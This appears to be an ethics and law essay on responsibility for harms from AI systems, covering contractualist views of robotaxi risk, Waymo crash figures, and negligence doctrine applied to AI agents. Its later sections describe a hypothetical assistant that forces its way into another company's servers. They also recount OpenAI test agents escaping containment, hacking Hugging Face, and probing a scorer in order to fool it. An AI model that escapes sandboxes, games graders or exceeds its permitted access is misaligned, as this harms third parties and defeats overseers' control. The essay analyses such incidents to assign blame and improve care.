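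The test's weakness is that it ignores who gets hurt. It would give the same answer if the fleet saved all 100 of the human drivers' victims, mostly drunk men in fast cars, but killed 60 children on their way to school. It also lets small benefits add up without limit. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. With enough viewers, their total disappointment would exceed Jones's pain, but most people think the station should cut the broadcast anyway.

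### A right not to be put at risk

A natural way to protect people like Jones is to give each person a right that no total benefit to others can override. We already think people have a right not to be killed. Perhaps they also have a right not to be endangered without their permission.

Taken strictly, that right would forbid the fleet, because the company violated the right of each of the 15. It would also forbid human drivers, gas boilers, aeroplanes flying over houses, keeping a dog, and even staying at home with the stove on, because each of these puts somebody at some small risk. Nobody could get consent from everyone at risk. A right that forbids both the fleet and the human drivers can't help us choose between them.

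One could limit the right to risks above a certain size. If a million people use the city's roads and share the danger equally, the fleet exposes each of them to a 6 in 100,000 risk of death over the set of trips. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would allow that. But it would also allow a hundred companies to each impose the same risk on the same people, for a combined risk of roughly 6 in 1,000 per person. A company near the limit could also split in two so that each part stayed well below it.

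The other option is to keep the right but let good enough reasons override it, which is probably what most people have in mind. A company would then always owe a justification to the people it endangers. That requirement is worth having, but we still need to know what counts as a justification.

### Justifying the fleet to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To apply it, one compares individual complaints one at a time, without adding them together. Jones's complaint prevails because it is stronger than any single viewer's.

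How we judge a risk depends on whether we consider people's complaints before the event (*ex ante*), when each person has only a chance of being hurt, or afterwards (*ex post*), when some of them are dead.

Before launch, the fleet is easy to justify because it lowers each of the million people's risk of dying from 10 in 100,000 under human drivers to 6 in 100,000. That includes the 15, who don't yet know who they are and would have good reason to say yes if asked on launch day.

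*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) gives the best-known defence of this approach. In one of its cases, a million children have a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. Another would give every child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children would die, but the second vaccine seems to be what each child, or a parent on the child's behalf, should want. Now suppose that a third vaccine would cure 999,000 children but would certainly not work for the other thousand, because of a genetic trait that doctors have already identified. The expected number of deaths is the same. But those thousand children have nothing to gain from the third vaccine, and each has a much stronger complaint against it than any child would have against the disability caused by the first, so using it would be wrong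 even though using the second would not be.

The same thing can happen to the 15. Suppose the company discovers that its cameras often fail to recognise people in wheelchairs, and that this caused all 15 deaths. The totals haven't changed, but the company can no longer tell wheelchair users that the fleet makes them safer.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that views this sensitive to what is known give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Such views also seem to reward ignorance. A company that never breaks down its test results by type of pedestrian can sincerely say that everyone's risk has fallen by the same amount. The maker of the health-care algorithm was in much the same position until outsiders compared Black and White patients. A defender could answer that the relevant risks are the ones a careful company would have found. That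 seems right, but it relies on a standard of care that the theory doesn't supply.

A harder problem is a policy of abducting a few people at random for fatal experiments that lead to a cure for a common disease. If the cure saves enough lives, the policy improves everyone's chances in advance, including those of the future victims. Frick responds by checking the plan stage by stage. At some stage, someone would have to drag away a particular person who has nothing to gain, and nobody could justify that step to her. The taxi fleet passes this check because no later step requires anyone to pick out a victim. Software that steers towards one identified person to spare others might fail it.

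Others find such repairs insufficient. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the view has consequences few contractualists could accept, and that they should judge from after the event instead. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) makes the milder claim that the view handles many public-health cases well but may never fit all our moral intuitions.

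Engineers also face the conflict John discusses, between saving the most people and saving those in the greatest danger. Suppose the taxi company has time to fix only one fault before launch. The first fault gives each of 100 road workers a 1 in 50 chance of dying, so fixing it would save two lives on average. The second gives each of a million pedestrians a 1 in 100,000 chance, so fixing it would save ten. Someone minimising expected deaths would fix the second, but on the *ex ante* view the company should fix the first, because each road worker has a much stronger complaint than any pedestrian does.

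### Judging afterwards

The position of the 15 looks very different after the event. Each has lost her life, and it isn't much comfort that the odds were good. The company can't discount her complaint on the grounds that her death was unlikely.

But each of the 55 would have an equally strong complaint if the company had not launched its cars, since each complaint concerns one death. When individual complaints are equally strong, many contractualists, including Scanlon, favor the larger group, which here is the 55. So the company may launch on this view too, although it now has something to regret, because it overrode a real complaint from the 15.

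The difficulty arises when a death is weighed against a smaller loss. If we compare the fleet with no trips at all, each person who dies has a complaint against people who would have had to take a slower bus. Her complaint always outweighs theirs, so the city has to ban both kinds of taxi. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging from after the event as a viable option, but acknowledges that this seems to prohibit many valuable activities we ordinarily allow. Scanlon's own answer was that people may carry on such activities if they take reasonable precautions.

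This matters for robotaxis because cheap rides create new trips. If 60 people die instead of 100 over the same distance, the fleet loses its whole advantage once people travel two-thirds further than before. Deaths on the extra trips result from giving other people a more convenient ride than the bus, not from saving other people's lives.

Suikkanen proposes a compromise, "risk-acknowledging" *ex post* contractualism, which counts both the harms that actually happen and the risks people have to live with. On this view, the 15 would presumably keep their complaint, but it would be weighed against everyone else's safer daily life. The idea is attractive, but it leaves open how to weigh living with a risk of 6 in 100,000 against one actual death.

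Whether the survivors and families are owed compensation also depends on the choice of viewpoint. Richard Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the *ex ante* view can't explain why victims of a justified risk should receive any. If the company had already justified the fleet to each of the 15, it's unclear what they could still complain about.

### A fair exchange of risks

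The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. To make this right workable, he allows an exception when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In ordinary traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but each is better off than if none of them could drive.

Hansson would ask what the arrangement had offered the 15. If they could use the taxis, and the streets had become safer for them as for everyone else, they took part in a fair exchange and were unlucky. The exchange was not fair to them if the taxis served only the business district while the cars were tested at night in a poor neighbourhood.

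Unlike the *ex ante* test, his applies to the whole arrangement. A person might be slightly worse off under one risk but much better off under a system that includes it, and that can be enough to pass the test. Who gets the benefits also matters, so a company that keeps nearly all of the gains is open to criticism even if no one's risk has gone up.

The terms "fair" and "advantage" in Hansson's test need much more definition. Whether the fleet is an advantage depends on what it is compared with. In the basic example it is better for everyone than human drivers, but it may be no improvement on a city with good trams. A non-driver who lives next to a busy road probably doesn't benefit fairly from ordinary traffic either, so one could read the test as a criticism of the way we already live.

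### What the robotaxi figures show

The real figures are better than those in the example. On 24 September 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, published a comparison covering five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, while human drivers would have had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three instead of the 58 that human drivers would have had.

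The company calculated these figures itself, although journals have peer-reviewed the method and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did a separate study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

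Both studies had to make human and robotaxi records comparable. A robotaxi company has to report even small bumps to the federal government, while people fail to report many crashes to the police, including about a third of those that cause injuries. Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for this. The IIHS researchers instead went through the robotaxi reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage.

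The comparison also covers only city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) points out that the cars often drive empty between rides, with nobody inside to injure. The fleet example is about deaths, and the cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, people on their phones and old cars. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the result therefore reflects automatic emergency braking more than self-driving software. This matters less to a city deciding what to allow, since the taxis would replace some drunk drivers, but it matters a lot to a sober, careful driver with a new car, whose own risk might go up if she switched.

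None of these figures shows how many people are in the position of the 15. If deaths fall from 100 to 60, the 60 could all be people who would have died anyway, or they could all be people who would otherwise have lived, with the original 100 all saved. Crash rates show only the difference of 40. Waymo's claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injury assumes one injured person per crash, and on that assumption the figure may well be right. But it's a net figure, so an unknown number of other people could have been hurt who otherwise would not have been.

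The breakdown by crash type suggests how the pattern of injuries changes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. Some of these rear-end crashes may be new ones that a human driver would have avoided, or they might all have happened anyway. We can't tell which from the rates.

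Before each release, Waymo uses a review separate from the comparison to decide whether any unreasonable risk remains. It doesn't treat the comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough.

### When the people at risk gain nothing

So far everyone in the city has shared the benefit. In a variant where some people don't, every total stays the same, but 900,000 of the million people ride in cars and taxis and the other 100,000 only walk. The fleet protects its passengers very well but is worse than human drivers at noticing pedestrians.

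| | Deaths under human drivers | Deaths under the fleet | Change in each person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 riders | 90 | 35 | Down by about 6 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 walkers | 10 | 25 | Up by 15 in 100,000 |

The fleet still kills 60 people instead of 100, saving 55 and killing 15 who would otherwise have lived. But now all 15 are walkers, who get no benefit from the taxis.

Someone minimising expected deaths would still launch. Someone judging *ex ante* would now refuse, because each walker stands to lose more than any rider stands to gain. Hansson would also refuse, because the arrangement doesn't work to the walkers' advantage. Someone judging *ex post* would still launch if ties are decided in favour of the larger number of people, even though this view was supposed to be stricter, because the comparison is again between 55 deaths and 15. Double effect doesn't settle the matter,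 since its fourth condition requires a proportionate reason without specifying whose benefit may count as one.

The *ex ante* answer seems the most convincing here, partly because the company has other options. Suppose it could make the cars brake harder for pedestrians, at the risk of more rear-end crashes. Pedestrian deaths would fall back to 10 and rider deaths would rise to 55. The total would be 65 instead of 60, so this option fails the test of lowest expected harm. But nobody would be in more danger than before, and riders would still be much safer than they were with human drivers. If the company chose the option with 60 deaths, it would have to tell pedestrians that it had put them in greater danger to make its customers safer still.

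Waymo doesn't appear to have this problem on city streets, where it reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and a nearly equal reduction for cyclists. But Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, which the department called an "imminent hazard". The people in those zones are a small and easily identified group, and a good average on city streets doesn't protect them.

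Riders may have consented to the risk in a way that other people haven't. A rider chooses the taxi and accepts its terms, although she may not have read them. A pedestrian can avoid the fleet only by staying indoors, so walking down the street hardly counts as agreeing to it. Cities and regulators can agree on her behalf, which is better than leaving the decision to the company. But in a city of 900,000 riders and 100,000 walkers, a large majority could vote for the more dangerous braking, and the vote wouldn't give the walkers any reason to accept it.

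Y's assistant is harder to defend than the taxis. The people whose documents leaked from Z had no dealings with Y, gained nothing from Alice's booking and never agreed to anything. A taxi fleet replaces something dangerous, but the assistant replaces Alice staying up until midnight to click a button, which wouldn't have exposed anyone's files. There is therefore no equivalent of the 55 people spared by the taxis to weigh against the leak.

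If nearly everyone used such assistants, one could perhaps call the risk a fair exchange, like the risk of traffic, in which I accept the danger from your assistant because I want to use my own. That would still leave out people who don't want one. The companies would also need to have removed whatever risk they could without much loss. Y could make its assistant stop and wait whenever it needs permission and Alice is asleep, though she might then lose her place in the class.

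## Could the harm have been foreseen, and by whom?

Nobody predicted what Y's assistant would do at midnight, and nobody at Y had heard of Alice, the class she wanted, or the maintenance that took her document offline. But most lawyers and philosophers think a person can be answerable for an accident without having foreseen it in detail, though they disagree about how much detail is enough.

### Exact events and kinds of harm

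One can describe the same leak more or less precisely.

| Description of the harm | Could Y have expected it? | What could Y have done about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant breaks into Z's servers at midnight to fetch Alice's card details, and thieves use other people's files | No | Nothing aimed at this event |
| The assistant gets round a security barrier when something blocks its errand, and exposes other people's data | Probably, if Y had tested it with files it couldn't open | Make it stop and wait, or limit what it can reach |
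| The assistant does some damage somewhere | Yes, as with almost any product | Nothing in particular, short of not selling it |

The middle description seems the right one for judging Y, because an engineer could have acted on it.

American courts use a similar standard. They ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant could have foreseen (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

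Judges can read "the same general nature" broadly or narrowly, as two cases about burns show, one Scottish and one English. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so it didn't matter that the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory worker lost his case. Someone had knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a chemical reaction nobody knew about made the liquid erupt shortly afterwards. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

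Y's lawyers would therefore describe the break-in as precisely as possible, and Z's lawyers would talk about unauthorised access in general. Abungu expects the same dispute in most lawsuits over AI agents.

The victim may also need to be foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard made a passenger drop a package. The fireworks inside exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty of care because nobody could have expected the guard's action to endanger her. On that approach, Z and the people whose files it stores have a good case against Y, since they are the obvious victims of an assistant that forces its way into cloud storage. A bank that has to refund money stolen from those people has a weaker case.

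### What reasonable care costs

A foreseeable harm doesn't by itself show that Y was negligent, because some harms would cost far too much to prevent. The best-known way of drawing the line comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who was supposed to look after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

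B < P × L

Suppose a precaution would cost Y $200,000 and remove a 1 in 50 chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $20 million ÷ 50, or $400,000. That is twice the cost, so Y would be negligent to go without the precaution. The result depends on how much risk the precaution removes. If it only halved the chance, to 1 in 100, it would save $200,000 on average. That equals its cost, so the test wouldn't settle whether Y was negligent.

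The Hand test applies the principle of lowest expected harm to a single precaution, so it has some of the same merits and faults. Under the test, Y can't ignore a loss just because Z would bear it. But the test also treats a broken spine as a sum of money to weigh against what the company saves by skipping the precaution. The legal scholar Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that people should prevent physical injury as far as they reasonably can, even when prevention costs more than the expected loss.

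A more practical difficulty is that Y may have no idea what the probability is. Barges had been breaking loose for centuries, but Y's assistant is new, and next month's version may behave differently. One engineer might put the chance of the $20 million loss at 1 in 20, which makes the expected loss $1 million and the precaution obviously required. Another might put it at 1 in 2,000, which makes the expected loss $10,000 and the precaution a waste of money.

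A company that doesn't know the exact chance of harm can sometimes calculate how high it would have to be to justify the precaution. At these prices, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 100, and the company may be able to tell whether its risk is above or below that. This method works badly for catastrophes. If the loss were $2 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 10,000, and hardly anyone could honestly say that a new system was safer than that.

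Y would do better to test the assistant first. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the assistant tends to break through barriers. If it does, the chance of the $20 million loss is 1 in 5. Otherwise there is no danger, so the overall chance is still 1 in 50. Suppose also that a $30,000 test would reveal the tendency. If Y runs the test and buys the $200,000 precaution only if the assistant has the tendency, Y spends $30,000 plus a tenth of $200,000, or $50,000 on average. Buying the precaution without testing costs four times as much, and doing nothing costs others $400,000 on average.

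The 1 in 10 is also a guess, but if the test is reliable, testing first is the cheapest course for any true figure between about 1% and 85%. So a company that doesn't know how likely a harm is may have a good excuse for skipping an expensive safeguard, but rarely for skipping a cheap test.

### Is unpredictability an excuse?

A developer could reply that testing doesn't help much, since nobody really understands how these models reach their decisions. Many legal scholars have argued that negligence law may be hard to apply to AI for this reason. If the people who built a system can't anticipate its behaviour, it seems unfair to expect a reasonable person to do so.

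Abungu rejects this reasoning because the developers chose to build something unpredictable. He borrows the idea of an *abstraction choice* from Andrew Selbst and colleagues. An engineer who designs a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and ignores where they come from. Similarly, the developer of a large neural network specifies the inputs and outputs and leaves training to find the rules that connect them. Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice. Developers make these choices because they lead to more capable systems than methods that people can follow step by step. Abungu thinks a company that has accepted unpredictability in return for performance shouldn't be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

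Abungu considers three replies. The first is that complex systems are unpredictable by nature, whatever their makers decide. He answers that developers still decide to build them, and could reduce the problem by attending to known risks earlier. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on understanding their models, but he says they mostly treat this as secondary to performance. The third is that everyone in the industry builds systems the same way. He answers that a common practice can still be careless, since courts have often found a whole industry's custom inadequate.

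The first reply deserves more weight than Abungu gives it. He lists decision trees and simple rule-based systems among the transparent alternatives, but neither could book Alice's class on an unfamiliar website, so Y could only choose between selling an opaque assistant and selling none. It is fair to hold Y responsible for that choice. But choosing to sell an unpredictable product didn't enable Y to predict what it would do. The argument therefore gives a strong reason for making Y answer for unexpected harm, and a weaker one for saying that Y should have foreseen a particular harm.

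Abungu's legal proposal is more modest than his argument. In American law, a judge first decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and in many states the answer depends partly on foreseeability. Some courts examine foreseeability so closely at this stage that a case can fail before it reaches a jury. Abungu wants courts to treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote.

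In his main example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Under the proposal, the family wouldn't have to show at the outset that anyone could have predicted the error. It wouldn't help Z, though, because it covers only personal injury, not purely financial losses.

### Who has a reason to look?

The makers of an AI system are usually in the best position to discover what it might do. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that they also have the least incentive to check. Ordinary users can't foresee the harm in their place, because they naturally predict an AI system's behaviour as they would a person's. We can guess what other people will do partly because they have similar bodies, upbringings and habits to ours. An AI system can sound like a person without being like us in any of these ways. Alice would never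 break into a server to get a place in a class, so it wouldn't occur to her that her assistant might.

A company may prefer not to test its system for dangers, because testing costs money and may delay a launch. If a test reveals a danger, the company has to fix the problem or release the product with a record that it knew. If it never runs the test, it can say that it didn't foresee the harm. Judging a company only by what it actually knew would therefore reward ignorance, which is why courts applying negligence law also consider what it should have known.

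But a court can't easily tell what an unperformed test would have shown. Rane would therefore make companies produce the evidence earlier. Regulators would require tests before release and make companies publish the results, and courts would judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do. A developer could rebut the presumptions against it with published analyses of the system's behaviour and independent tests that cover how people really use the system.

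Rane's claim about incentives is probably too sweeping for the largest AI companies, which test their models extensively and publish much of what they find. They have reputations to protect, and a dangerous model can harm its own maker. The claim better fits a small firm that buys a model, turns it into a booking assistant and hopes someone else has tested it.

### Hindsight and unlimited liability

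The opposite worry is that almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for flood precautions. Three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Another group got parallel evidence but learned that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

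Judges know about this problem, and Abungu notes that American courts try to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. This is hard with AI agents. After the midnight break-in, an investigator could search millions of lines of test records and find one run in which the assistant had tried a locked door. That run would look like a warning, but before the break-in it would have been one odd result among thousands.

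A broad description of the harm, such as "unauthorised actions", worsens hindsight bias. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that liability for injuries nobody could foresee is too demanding and is unlikely to make people more careful, since they can't guard against unforeseeable harm. Abungu responds that companies can still take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. He also thinks helping injured people get a hearing is a worthwhile aim in itself.

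A general duty to be careful with unpredictable products makes sense, but a company needs to be able to meet it. One safeguard against hindsight is to ask what information the people involved had on a particular date, and what a sensible person would have done with only that information.

### When ignorance is no excuse

The philosopher Holly Smith discussed *culpable ignorance* in a 1983 article, using the example of a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. The doctor meant well and believed the treatment was safe. But a recent issue of his medical journal had explained the danger, and he hadn't bothered to read it. His ignorance doesn't excuse him, because he is to blame for being ignorant.

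This is a case of *tracing*, which bases blame for a harm on an earlier choice. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A very drunk driver may be unable to recognise or respond to reasons by the time he hits someone. He is still responsible if he was able to do so when he started drinking and could reasonably have been expected to know where the drinking might lead. In the midnight case, the earlier choice was made when somebody at Y decided what to test.

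Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have foreseen the later harm when they made the earlier choice. He imagined Jeff, who at fifteen wants to be popular and deliberately makes himself more like the rude, confident boys at his school. It works, and the habits last. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off cruelly without realising that he is doing anything wrong. We blame him, even though at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen anything about those employees.

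Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that this describes the harm too precisely. Jeff didn't need to foresee the layoffs, only that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk, which a fifteen-year-old can foresee. So the disputes about tracing and negligence both depend on how much detail a person has to foresee.

Their reply works better for Jeff than for many engineers, because it is fairly obvious that someone who becomes unkind will treat people unkindly. But suppose an engineer at Y decided two years ago to reward the assistant for finishing errands quickly. That decision contributed to the break-in, but it probably seemed as harmless as rewarding a waiter for fast service. Tracing would be much more convincing if it led to the colleague who saw the assistant get past a login page in a trial last month and didn't mention it.

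Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, set a stricter condition, that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act or omission the person knew was wrong. This would excuse a company where nobody thought of testing for break-ins but condemn one where somebody thought of it and decided against it. That seems too lenient, because never thinking about an obvious danger can itself show how little someone cares about the people it threatens.

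### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the closed test environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were doing exercises designed to measure how well they could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated account of what its staff had noticed, which makes the incident unusually useful for studying foresight.

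| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicated through a channel nobody had approved and reached the internet | One internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI took offline and rebuilt | Responders found signs of an administrator-level intrusion, but the leaders in charge didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication |
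| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Staff had fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and, from 11 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI realised |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then connect its agents to the intrusion | Security staff, who informed Hugging Face |
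| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The public |

Nobody could have predicted the exact events. The agents used previously unknown security flaws, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Even the motive was surprising. The day after the disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, later investigated at OpenAI's request. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

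The kind of harm was easier to foresee. OpenAI had built its test environment partly to prevent uncontrolled access to outside networks, so it had foreseen that agents might reach them. It had also known for a decade that models exploit flaws in how people score them. Fortune adds that safety researchers and policy analysts had been giving warnings for years. None of this proves negligence, because a careful company would build such safeguards. But since OpenAI had foreseen the possibility, it had to respond sensibly to signs that the safeguards had gaps.

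How much OpenAI knew depends on which people one counts as OpenAI. One team knew in late May that the company's models were getting onto the internet, and Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company knew. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' improvised channel or see why it mattered. The responders on 27 June had already identified that channel, so people at the company had most of the warning they needed between them but hadn't put it together. That may well excuse some of the individuals, but it can't reasonably excuse the company, because passing on warnings is part of taking care.

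The alert on 27 June is the clearest case for the Hand test. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing the evaluation would have cost $200,000 in lost time and that a serious intrusion would cost $20 million. A pause was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an intrusion by more than 1 percentage point. Staff had just learned that agents trained to exploit security flaws were communicating outside their instructions and using an internal service to move around the network. It's hard to see how anyone could have been confident that the risk was below 1%.

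However, a short pause might have changed little. OpenAI shut down the affected service on 5 July and repaired it, but the agents were back on the internet within a day of the evaluations resuming. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to work out what the agents were doing. Acting in late May might have achieved more, because the main model behind the intrusion was in training during the weeks when the unapproved channel and internet access were available.

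OpenAI later found that training had reinforced related behaviour. Models had learned to probe their surroundings for another way to finish a task when the tools for it were missing or broken. Some earned rewards by doing so, and the behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. In one exercise, an agent found a way to copy the program it was supposed to recreate and received a reward for the copy.

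Vargas's objection has some force here. The people who designed those exercises months earlier knew in general that models take shortcuts, but little about their work suggested an attack on another company. The objection is much weaker for the decisions of late June and early July, which were made about two weeks before the harm, when the warning signs closely resembled what followed.

OpenAI might have noticed the change during training if it had looked. It already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but mainly on agents doing coding work inside the company. It says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim needs some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and a detector usually does well on the case that prompted it. But OpenAI could have considered,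 as a precaution in June, using its existing tool on more of its research, without knowing what would happen in July.

OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." That is fair, but employees saw the signals at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out. They didn't understand where the signals might lead, and it was nobody's job to find out. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It could have adopted that rule in June, since it requires no new technology.

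*What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, a commentary on the incident, is harsher and calls the decision to let the models continue training after the outage "utterly insane". That judgement benefits from hindsight that the staff on 7 July didn't have. They had found the weaknesses, fixed them and told the maker of the affected software. But they had just dealt with an administrator-level intrusion during a test of hacking ability, and before starting again, a cautious person would have wanted to know what the agents had been doing. Resuming looks like a mistake even without hindsight, though not a reckless one.

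This judgement relies heavily on OpenAI's account of who knew what in May and June, because METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own conduct is in question, but some of its admissions are unflattering, which makes them more credible. Outsiders still can't tell whether other people noticed something and kept quiet.

The incident also makes similar harm easier for other companies to foresee. OpenAI's investigation found that on 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to break out of its environment to get the files, and failed. Alice's assistant did something very similar when it couldn't open her document, except that it succeeded. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real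 systems during testing. If Y had released its assistant in 2024, it could have argued with some plausibility that no reasonable company would have thought to test for this, but a company releasing one now would find that much harder to argue.

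## If nobody intended or foresaw the harm, is anyone to blame?

Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, so we can argue about who should have acted on those signs. In other cases, there is no warning. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias predicted that learning machines would cause more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. Philosophers are still arguing about the paper.

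### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from how we already divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, since everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Either way, whoever had control is responsible. A maker passes control to the user by explaining in an instruction manual what to expect.

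Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that adjusts its walk to save battery power. It learns that galloping uses less power, gallops through the family's flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. In another, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

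The argument has six steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack that control, because it changes its own rules as it works and nobody can read off from a neural network what it has learned.
3. The operators lack control too, because the machine may work too fast for them, have information they don't have, or run where no expert is available.
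4. What the machine does therefore belongs to the machine, not to its maker or its user, and a machine can't take the blame.
5. The harm still calls for somebody to be responsible.
6. We can't just give up these machines, because no fixed program could do their work.

If all six steps are right, society will keep facing harms that call for a culprit when there is nobody it can fairly choose.

Step 2 is weaker for many of today's products than for the machines Matthias had in mind, which keep learning after customers buy them. Companies usually finish training a language model before they release it, so Alice's assistant wouldn't have learned to break into servers from Alice. Y couldn't check what the assistant would do in every situation, but Y could test the same model its customers would use, which gives it more control than the maker of the robot dog had.

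Matthias defends step 5 the least. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The vehicle falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost, but he doesn't call this a gap. His reason for treating the robot dog differently seems to be that we are coming to depend on learning machines everywhere, so accidents without a culprit will become too common to ignore. The problem might grow for that reason, but this doesn't explain why any one of these accidents needs a culprit.

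He adds in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling this type of lift without warning people of its dangers. He sets that aside as a different point, but several of his critics think it is the main one.

### Blame without control

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject step 1. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but they hold her responsible because she knew a seizure was possible, could weigh the risk, and decided to drive. They say the same about someone who uses a self-driving car. He can't predict what the car will do on a particular street, but he knows, or should know, that cars hit cyclists.

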